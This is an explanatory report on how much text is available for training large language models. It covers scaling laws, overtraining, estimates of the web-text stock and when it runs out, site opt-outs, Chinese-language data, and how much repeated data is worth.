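# Data scarcity in large language models: how much training data is left, and what data exchanges and public data reserves add

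## What training data is and what it means for it to run short

Training data is the material a machine-learning system learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, most of it is text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. Bigger models need more of it, and the computing power developers can buy is growing faster than the supply of good text. Data is running short when adding computing power improves a model less than it would have with more or better data. This kind of shortage can begin long before the text runs out.

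### Tokens, corpora and the stages of training

Developers measure text in tokens, the units a model reads. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. A 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens is about eight million such novels. The count depends on the software that splits text into tokens, so small differences between two developers' totals mean little.

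A model's corpus is the body of text it trains on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. The companies behind the leading closed models seldom publish such details.

Training happens in stages, and each stage uses a different kind of data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token, and training then adjusts the model according to how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer, so this stage can use trillions of tokens.

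A pretrained model continues text well but answers questions poorly. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples that pair a request with a good response. People write some of these examples, and stronger models write others. A further round of training uses judgements about which of two answers is better.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of material. For subjects with checkable answers, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task several times, a grader marks each attempt, and training shifts the model towards what the better attempts had in common. The developer supplies the task, the tools and the automatic grader, together called a training environment, and the model writes the text it learns from. So a developer could use up every book in print and still have plenty of coding tasks, or the reverse.

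### The Chinchilla law and the compute rule

How much text does pretraining need? The standard starting point is the work of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. For each they recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Then they fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their advice:

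L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

- E is the floor. Language is partly unpredictable, and no model of any size can guess every next word. The fitted value is about 1.69.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to hold all the patterns in the text. The fit gives A ≈ 406 and α ≈ 0.34.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on too little text, with B ≈ 411 and β ≈ 0.28.

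Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly. Doubling the data multiplies the last term by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, so it removes only about 18% of the remaining penalty.

Training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to train a bigger model on less text.

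Earlier advice was to spend most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

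A training run of 5×10^26 operations would use about 13 times the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. If compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, then setting D = 20N gives C = 120N². N is therefore the square root of 5×10^26 ÷ 120, or about 2 trillion parameters, and D is about 41 trillion tokens. Four times the compute doubles both, to about 4 trillion parameters and 82 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens, with wide error bars.

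The number 20 is only a rough guide. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a calibration against real training runs, and the fitted constants give a different ratio. For the same 5×10^26 operations, minimising the formula with the constants above gives a model of about 0.7 trillion parameters trained on some 120 trillion tokens, three times the data, but the predicted loss is only about 0.005 lower. Because the curve is nearly flat around its minimum, a forecast of data demand can be wrong by a factor of three while the forecast of performance hardly changes. The largest model in the original fit was also more than a hundred times smaller than the one in the example. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the law treats every token as new, so training that repeats text needs a modified version.

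### Why developers use more data than the rule suggests

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations per token. A developer who expects heavy use will therefore train a smaller model on far more text to make up for its size. This is called overtraining, though the term doesn't imply a fault in the model.

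Meta's Llama 3 8B illustrates the trade-off between model size and training data. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7×10^23 operations. Under the rule of thumb, the same compute would train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, that larger model's loss would be only about 0.02 lower (a rough figure, since Meta's corpus differs from the one used to fit the formula), but it would take nearly ten times as much compute to run. After about 5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model has saved as much compute as its training took.

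Llama 3 8B has about 94 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, but it used only about 10 times the data that the rule recommends for its compute. Reports of "100x overtraining" usually refer to the ratio, so multiplying data demand by 100 at a fixed training budget greatly overstates it.

How much overtraining is worthwhile depends on how people use the model. Using a simple model of a developer's costs and revenue, Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining by up to 100 times, measured by the ratio, might make commercial sense. The case for overtraining is stronger if a model attempts each problem many times, because each attempt costs less on a small model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included the cost of repeated attempts and found that the best choice shifted to much smaller models trained on much more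 text. They then trained such models and confirmed that they performed better for the same running budget. All of their models had under a billion parameters, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

Developers were already doing this. The ratios below come from van Duijn and colleagues and a dataset that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, the "active" ones, for each token.

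| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | 22 (400 per active parameter) |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | 16 (484 per active parameter) |

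Kimi K2 looks slightly undertrained if we divide its training tokens by its total parameters, but heavily overtrained if we divide by its active parameters. The compute rule should use the active count, because inactive parameters add no computation.

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of 257 models. The median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. For mixtures of experts, it was 1,640 per active parameter. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A forecast that assumes 20 tokens per parameter will therefore underestimate the data demand of most models that companies release.

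### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

So far "more data" has meant more tokens of the same sort. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three meanings of data scarcity, a distinction that is useful throughout this report.

A developer has a shortage of quantity when it can't get enough more of the kind of material it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or programming tasks at the current level of difficulty.

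A corpus is short of high-quality data when it covers a skill but most of its examples are poor. For instance, it may include a million homework answers in mathematics but few careful step-by-step solutions by experts.

A corpus lacks coverage when some skills or knowledge do not appear in it at all. Forethought gives the example of building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The corpus may contain thousands of finished models but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one. Operating factory machines is another example.

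A remedy for one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Collecting another billion web pages adds quantity, but if nobody has written down how to run the machine, the new pages won't explain it either. Throwing out the worst half of a corpus raises its average quality but halves its quantity. Repeating a good corpus stretches the quantity but adds no new skill. The line between quality and coverage can blur. An expert's worked solution adds coverage if the corpus doesn't already show the method, and quality if it does. Still, a claim that "data is running out" is hard to test until the person making it says whether they mean quantity, quality or coverage.

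*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that two corpora with the same number of tokens can differ in how much they repeat, how difficult they are and what they cover.

### What "high quality" means in practice

Nobody has a direct measure of the quality of a text for training. In practice the phrase describes whatever survives a series of filters.

Most pipelines start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a typical one. Its developers blocked known malicious sites and kept pages that a classifier confidently identified as English or Chinese. They also removed duplicates and trained small language models to filter out what fixed rules had missed. One of these models removed lines that were not running prose. DeepSeek also removes mass-produced and templated pages, to reduce the risk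 that its models degrade from training on machine-written text.

Developers disagree about how much to rely on models to judge the quality of training data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaning most of a corpus with simple rules and using classifiers only where the rules failed, because a classifier can pass its own biases on to the corpus. This concern is reasonable, since Van Duijn and colleagues note that automatic filters against offensive language can discard legitimate text in dialects such as African American English, which leaves a gap in the corpus's coverage.

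Removing duplicates reduces the count of available data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) first removed exact copies, then passages with nearly the same meaning, and lost 11.6% of its tokens. Most of the overlap was between collections that other groups had derived from Common Crawl, so estimating supply by adding up the published sizes of such collections counts many pages twice. The paper also removed documents that shared thirteen consecutive words with a test question, because a model that has seen the questions can score well from memory.

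Developers make the final choice between filters by training small models on differently filtered versions of a corpus, comparing the models' loss and test scores, and keeping the version that does best. Villalobos and colleagues report that carefully filtered web text can beat hand-picked collections of books and papers in such tests, although researchers used to assume those collections were the better data.

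What counts as high-quality data can also depend on how long a model is trained. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared raw web text with the output of five quality filters, using models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Models with at least 330 million parameters performed better on the raw text once they had trained for long enough. A likely reason is that filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. The datasets held at most 10 billion tokens, over three thousand times fewer than DeepSeek's corpus, and the result may not carry over to that scale. If it does, pages that filters reject today may become useful once developers have enough compute to train for longer.

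### The order of the questions

Anyone judging whether data is running short has to answer these questions in roughly this order, because each answer depends on the one before it.

1. Which stage of training is at issue, and is the complaint about quantity, quality or coverage?
2. How much suitable material exists, after removing duplicates and text too poor to use?
3. How fast is training using it up, given the growth of compute and the number of tokens per parameter that developers really choose?
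4. How far can a developer stretch the same material by repeating it?
5. How much can models usefully write or rewrite for themselves?
6. What can money or public policy add, whether by commissioning new work, licensing private collections, trading on exchanges or opening government records and libraries? How much of that is new to the corpus?
7. If a gap remains after all this, how much capability does it cost?

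## Estimating how much text exists and when training will use it up

Many claims about when AI will run out of data trace back to a 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated how much public text people had written, projected how fast training sets would grow, and calculated when a training set would be as large as the supply of text. Their median estimate was 2028, with an 80% probability that it would happen between 2026 and 2032. The calculation is short enough to redo by hand, with newer numbers where they exist.

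The stock of text is "used up" when a single training run includes all of it, since training doesn't destroy text. Ten developers who each train on the same 30 trillion tokens have together used 30 trillion tokens of the stock, not 300 trillion.

### Counting the text on the web

Nobody can count the web directly. Villalobos and colleagues started from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, and used the size of Google's index as a stand-in. They multiplied and divided three numbers:

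- Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
- An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. In the Common Crawl archive, the average rose from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021.
- A token takes up about 4 bytes, with a range of 2 to 5.

Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes per page and dividing by 4 bytes per token gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, probably because the researchers ran a simulation that drew each input from its range, and the ranges for page count and bytes per token lean towards more text. Most of the uncertainty comes from the page count, whose upper end is twelve times its lower end.

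They estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. Using user statistics for the big platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that figure by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years, assuming that the average user writes the same amount every year. The total includes private messages and social media posts behind a login, so it is an upper bound on what a crawler could reach.

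| Body of text | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

The evidence conflicts on how fast the indexed web is growing. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade even though people keep publishing, perhaps because new pages only replace the 2% to 16% of links that die each year. But the number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year for the index's growth. The exact figure matters little because training sets have grown so much faster.

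### From raw text to the effective stock

Much of this text is useless for training. To estimate how much, Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much other researchers had discarded. In one experiment, ordinary filters cut a Common Crawl sample to 20% of its size, and models did best when trained on half of what remained, or 10% of the original. Another group removed only about 30% of its web text at the filtering stage, and its models still beat those trained on hand-picked corpora. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance.

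The other adjustment raises the estimate, because a model can be trained on the same text several times and keep improving, though each extra pass helps less. The experiments behind this adjustment put the maximum gain at between 3 and 15 times the original data. The estimate caps the range at 5, because a gain of 15 would take far more passes than the one to four that developers usually make. The published summary gives the range as 2 to 5.

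Taking the geometric middle of each range, 20% for quality and about 3.2 for repetition:

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion tokens

The published estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The calculation implies that the usable text, counted once, is only about 100 trillion tokens. Training on the full 300 trillion would mean going through that text about three times or more, so the smaller figure is the better one for estimating when new text will run out.

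### Two models of demand

The simpler of the two forecasting models assumes that training sets will keep growing at their past rate. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Four more years of growth at that rate gives 10 trillion × 2.4⁴, or about 330 trillion tokens, which leads to the median date of 2028.

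Past growth depended on a rapid rise in computing power, which might slow. The other model therefore begins with a forecast of the largest training run and works out how much data it needs. Combining C = 6ND with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives:

D = √(20C ÷ 6)

Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to reach 5×10^28 operations in 2028, which would call for about 410 trillion tokens. They estimated that the effective stock of text would have grown to around 400 trillion tokens by then. Their projection based on compute closely matches their projection based on past dataset growth until about 2030. After that, the compute-based projection grows more slowly because chips, electricity and money limit the size of a training run. The final projection gives the two equal weight.

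More recently, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the square-root rule, training data would grow 2.2 times a year, close to its historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

Overtraining brings the date forward. Training at five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much data and moves the median date to 2027. Training at 100 times the recommended ratio moves it to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable assumption for the largest models, since overtraining costs most at that scale.

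### Why the 2022 forecast was wrong

Two years earlier, the same group had been much more pessimistic. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. The median date was mid-2024 when they extrapolated from past growth in training sets, and early 2024 when they worked from compute. They expected low-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. But they gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

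The forecast of demand held up well, but the estimate of supply was too low. It put the world's stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion, and models trained on two or three times the estimated stock kept getting better.

The 2022 study assumed that good data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and papers, so the limited supply of curated material capped its estimate. Villalobos and colleagues say the later finding that well-filtered web text can outperform curated collections raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models benefit from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes raise the 2022 estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the increase to the new figure. The 2022 study estimated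 only English text, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

This history is a reason to be wary of the 2024 estimate too. The estimated stock grew by a factor of ten or more within two years because researchers found a better way to use web text, which required no new writing. Another such discovery could raise it again. The estimate could also fall if extra training passes over the same text turn out to be worth less at large scale than they were in experiments.

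### The largest disclosed training sets

The largest training set any developer disclosed in 2025 or 2026 appears to be about 48 trillion tokens, for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives 45 trillion for Inkling, an American model. Both models were also trained on images, audio and video, and neither total comes with a separate count for text.

Among models that work mainly with text, Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, still has the largest training set, which Epoch AI lists at 36 trillion tokens. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports more than 35 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion for its larger model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes six models trained on up to 22 trillion.

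| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | over 35 trillion | 730 |
| Inkling | 2026 | 45 trillion, all media | 1,100 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2026 | 48 trillion, all media | 3,200 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 15 trillion | 640 |

The historical trend in the 2024 forecast implied training sets of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. The largest disclosed training set is a little smaller than that, and the disclosed maximum for text hasn't grown since April 2025. One possible reason is that developers are already struggling to find more good text. *Kimi K2* (2025) refers to the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human" data. Developers may also have found that effort spent on later stages of training brings larger gains.

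Alternatively, the leading companies may use far more data and not publish the numbers. None of the models in the table used nearly as much compute as the largest training runs. MiMo-V2.5 took roughly 4×10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of the 5×10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. If all of Grok 4's compute had gone into pretraining, the rule of 20 would give the 41 trillion tokens calculated earlier, and fivefold overtraining would give about 91 trillion.

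Even published totals need some care.

- They may include text that models wrote. About 10 trillion of the tokens that *K2-Horizon*'s developers prepared for pretraining are synthetic. If all of them went into the 22-trillion-token corpus, only about 12 trillion came from existing text.
- They depend on how the software splits text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.
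- A larger model doesn't always mean a larger training set. Xiaomi's bigger model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, used only 27 trillion tokens, according to akmaier, in *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*.
- Some figures in databases are probably estimates. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, three times the total for MiMo-V2.5. That is close to what you get by dividing the model's estimated compute by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters, so it looks like a calculation rather than a disclosure.

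More disclosure about training data would help, but the trend isn't encouraging. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the document meant to describe Inkling's training data.

### Working out the years left

If the stock stays fixed and training sets grow at a constant rate:

years left = ln(stock ÷ current use) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens and a single training run now uses 48 trillion, with use growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, one run would use the whole stock in ln(300 ÷ 48) ÷ ln(2.4) = 1.83 ÷ 0.88, or about 2.1 years. Counting from the end of 2026, that would be early 2029.

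The table below varies the stock of text and the growth rate of training datasets. The stocks of 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens are the ends of the published interval, and 100 trillion is also roughly the amount of usable text without repetition. Growth of 1.8 times per year fits the rise from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 to 48 trillion for MiMo-V2.5 about two years later. Epoch AI gives a rate of 3.7 times per year for language models in general.

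| Stock (tokens) | Growth 1.8× a year | Growth 2.4× a year | Growth 3.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 300 trillion | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 5.2 years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years |

The estimated dates range from mid-2027 to early 2032. Growth of 3.7 times a year looks too high for recent models. At that rate, training sets would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 205 trillion by spring 2026, and no developer has disclosed one close to that size. If the slower rate continues, the largest disclosed training sets will exceed the amount of usable new text in early 2028 and the effective stock in early 2030. Both dates are about six months later if the projection starts from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, which are all text.

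The date depends on the logarithm of the stock, so even large changes in the stock move it relatively little. At 2.4-fold annual growth, doubling the stock delays the date by only about nine and a half months. A tenfold error in the stock, which is the width of the published interval, moves the date by 2.6 years. Letting the stock grow by 5% a year adds less than two months to the central case.

Overtraining is harder to adjust for because it is easy to count twice. If a developer keeps compute the same but uses five times as many tokens per parameter, current use rises 2.2-fold and the central answer falls from 2.1 years to 1.2. But the models in the table of training sets are already heavily overtrained. MiMo-V2.5 used 160 times the recommended ratio, so its 48 trillion tokens already include the effect. The adjustment makes sense only when the token count is estimated from compute using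 the rule of 20, as it was for Grok 4.

Progress would slow gradually after a training run uses the whole stock of text, because developers can keep making models bigger while the data stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. The early effect would be mild because, in the Chinchilla formula, limited data adds only about 0.04 to the model's loss at 300 trillion tokens, on top of a floor of 1.69.

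### Sites that withdraw permission and sites that fall silent

The stock estimate includes all text that exists, whether or not anyone may use it. Many site owners now refuse permission, usually in their terms of service or in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages automated crawlers may fetch but doesn't block crawlers that ignore it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, July 2024) audited the rules of about 14,000 web domains that supply common training corpora. Within a single year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used corpus of web text, and at least 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

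Refusing has become easier since then. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of about a fifth of websites, announced that more than a million customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. It also said it would block them on new sites unless the owner allowed them. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that publishers in China have begun adding bans on AI training.

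By the same formula, at 2.4-fold growth, removing 5% of the stock brings the date forward by about three weeks, and removing 45% by about eight months. These figures are rough because C4 is mostly English and dates from 2019, and the restrictions on it may not match those on the wider web. Developers also keep old crawls, so when a site adds a restriction, it mainly cuts off text published later.

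Site owners' restrictions reduce the quality of the available text more than the quantity, because the owners who update their rules tend to run active sites with edited or recent material, such as news. A developer who follows these rules can still find trillions of tokens, but they will cover recent events less well.

Public question-and-answer sites pose a different problem because people now write less on them. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Because the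 fall is relative to similar sites, a general decline in such forums is unlikely to explain it.

The loss is tiny in tokens. Stack Overflow has roughly 60 million questions and answers. At an assumed 250 tokens each, that is 15 billion tokens, or 0.005% of the effective stock. But the loss can leave gaps in coverage. A programming tool released last month, for example, may have no public discussion of its bugs. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once posted publicly, so the companies that run the chatbots hold a record that used to be public.

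New pages are also a less reliable source than old ones because models write a growing share of them.

### Chinese as the case of one language

A worldwide total can hide a shortage in a particular language. Stan reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. The figures come from W3Techs, a company that surveys the technologies and languages that websites use.

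If Chinese makes up 1.3% of the text on the indexed web, that would be 6.6 trillion raw tokens. About 1.3 trillion of those would be usable, equivalent to around 4 trillion if developers train on them repeatedly. A developer who wanted a fifth of a 36-trillion-token corpus to be in Chinese would need about 7 trillion tokens and would already be short.

But W3Techs counts websites, not words. A shop's home page and an encyclopedia with millions of articles each count as one site. The survey also covers only popular sites and leaves out what people write inside apps. So the 1.3% suggests there are few Chinese websites, but it is a poor measure of how much Chinese text exists. If Chinese sites had on average four times as much text as others, the share of text would be about 5% and the effective stock about 16 trillion tokens.

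Much Chinese text is written inside apps. Stan reports that WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share data with outside developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, train their own language models. The shortage is therefore probably worse for independent laboratories than for these companies, though privacy law and users' expectations also limit how the owners can use the data.

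This shortage apparently doesn't hurt Chinese models much on broad exams. Before any fine-tuning, *DeepSeek-V4*'s larger model scored 93.1% and 90.8% on two sets of exam questions in Chinese and 90.1% on a comparable set in English. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores don't show that the model is equally good in both languages, but a severe shortage ought to produce a gap between them. One explanation is that a model can learn chemistry from English text and answer questions about it in Chinese.

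Knowledge of local life is harder to learn from text in another language. The same model scored only 51.1% on MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in many languages, although that test may be harder. DeepSeek built a larger multilingual corpus for this model, partly to capture rarer knowledge from different cultures. For Chinese, and even more for languages with less text online, the shortage seems to be in what the text covers.

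### Errors to look for

Comparing raw text with filtered training sets is a common error that overstates how much text is left. Epoch AI notes that the largest public datasets, such as Common Crawl before filtering, are about ten times larger than the largest training sets. If only 20% of that text is usable, they hold about twice as much as those training sets. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, of which about 26 trillion would then be usable, fewer than Qwen3 was trained on. Developers must already be running their own crawls, keeping more than a fifth of the text, repeating it or adding material from elsewhere.

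Another mistake is to treat a yearly flow as a stock, or the reverse. People uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, but most of that text is in messages and posts that crawlers can't reach, so the estimate doesn't mean the world produces enough for a new record training run every year. Even if the indexed web grows by 10% a year, it gains about 51 trillion raw tokens, or 10 trillion usable ones. Adding up different developers' training sets is the opposite mistake, because the sets overlap heavily. About 70% of *Motif 3*'s corpus comes from a single family of public datasets, Nemotron.

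The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers only the indexed web, not all text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. They doubt that much of this will end up in training sets, because using it would violate people's privacy, its quality is probably lower, and rival companies each control a part. Using all of it would delay the date when training runs out of new text by only about a year and a half. The 300 trillion also leaves out company records, government archives and books that nobody has put online. Nobody knows how many usable tokens these hold, and they may matter more for the skills they cover than for their size.

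## Calculating what repeated data is worth

The estimate of the effective stock assumes that repeating the usable text makes it worth about three times as much. That multiplier comes from experiments published in 2023. Later experiments suggest that it depends on the model's size and how the developer trains it, and that repeating the text too many times makes a model worse.

### Why repeated text leads to overfitting

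A model overfits when it learns details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. On the first pass every passage is new, so the model can predict it only from patterns it learned elsewhere, such as grammar and common facts. By the tenth pass it can also predict the passage from memory. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, but its loss on unseen text levels off and then rises.

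Larger models reach this point sooner because they have more parameters to store such details. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained eight models of different sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The model with 127 million parameters had its lowest loss on unseen text after about 15 epochs, and the one with 2 billion after about four. The three smallest models showed no clear sign of getting worse even after 64 epochs.

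### The effective-data formula

The usual starting point is a formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. It converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. D′ is the effective data, which replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value. It is fitted at about 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

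For four epochs, R is 3 because the first pass isn't a repeat. Then 3 ÷ 15.4 is 0.195, e^(−0.195) is 0.823, and 15.4 × (1 − 0.823) is 2.73. Adding the first pass gives 3.73U, so four passes are worth 3.73 times the original text.

| Epochs | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97U | 97% of a fresh one |
| 4 | 3.73U | 91% |
| 16 | 10.6U | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2U | 36% |
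| No limit | 16.4U | approaches zero |

The last row shows the maximum multiplier, 1 + R\*. With 100 trillion usable tokens, four epochs would be worth 373 trillion fresh tokens and 16 epochs about 1,060 trillion, and no amount of repetition could be worth more than 1,640 trillion. The stock estimate uses a much lower multiplier of 3.2, which by the same formula takes only about 3.4 epochs to reach.

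There is good evidence that repeating data for a few epochs does little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks also hardly changed up to about four epochs. The researchers also replaced half of a text corpus with code without lowering those scores, so a developer short of text could double the corpus with code and then repeat it four times.

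The formula is much less reliable for heavy repetition, because under it repeats can become worthless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in some runs and removed those runs before fitting the constant. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those did worse than the single pass.

### Adding a penalty for overfitting

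Lovelace and colleagues handle repetition differently. They count every repeated token as if it were fresh and then add a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·(N/U)

The penalty grows with the number of repeats, R, and with parameters per unique token, N/U. The fitted value of P is about 0.023. A model with 500 million parameters that trains for eight epochs (seven repeats) on 500 million unique tokens has a penalty of 0.023 × 7 × 1, or 0.16.

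They fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. It accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeated data, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A fuller version, P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ, accounted for 99%. Its exponent on R is about 1.7, so each further epoch does more damage than the last.

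A law can fit existing runs well and still be a poor guide to new ones. To test this, Lovelace and colleagues fixed the amount of unique text and compute, used each of three laws to calculate the best model size and number of epochs, and trained the three resulting models. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 operations. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The three middle columns use the published constants of the fuller version to break down the loss above the floor E.

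| Law that chose the model | Choice | Model too small | Too little data | Repetition | Predicted perplexity | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 21.1 | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 950 million, 7 epochs | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.7 | 19.34 |
| Added penalty | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 18.4 | 17.73 |

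The largest model performed best by a clear margin, and the formula predicted the gaps between models well. The model selected using the new law also had the lowest perplexity in tests with less compute or less text, though the margin was under 1% in one of them.

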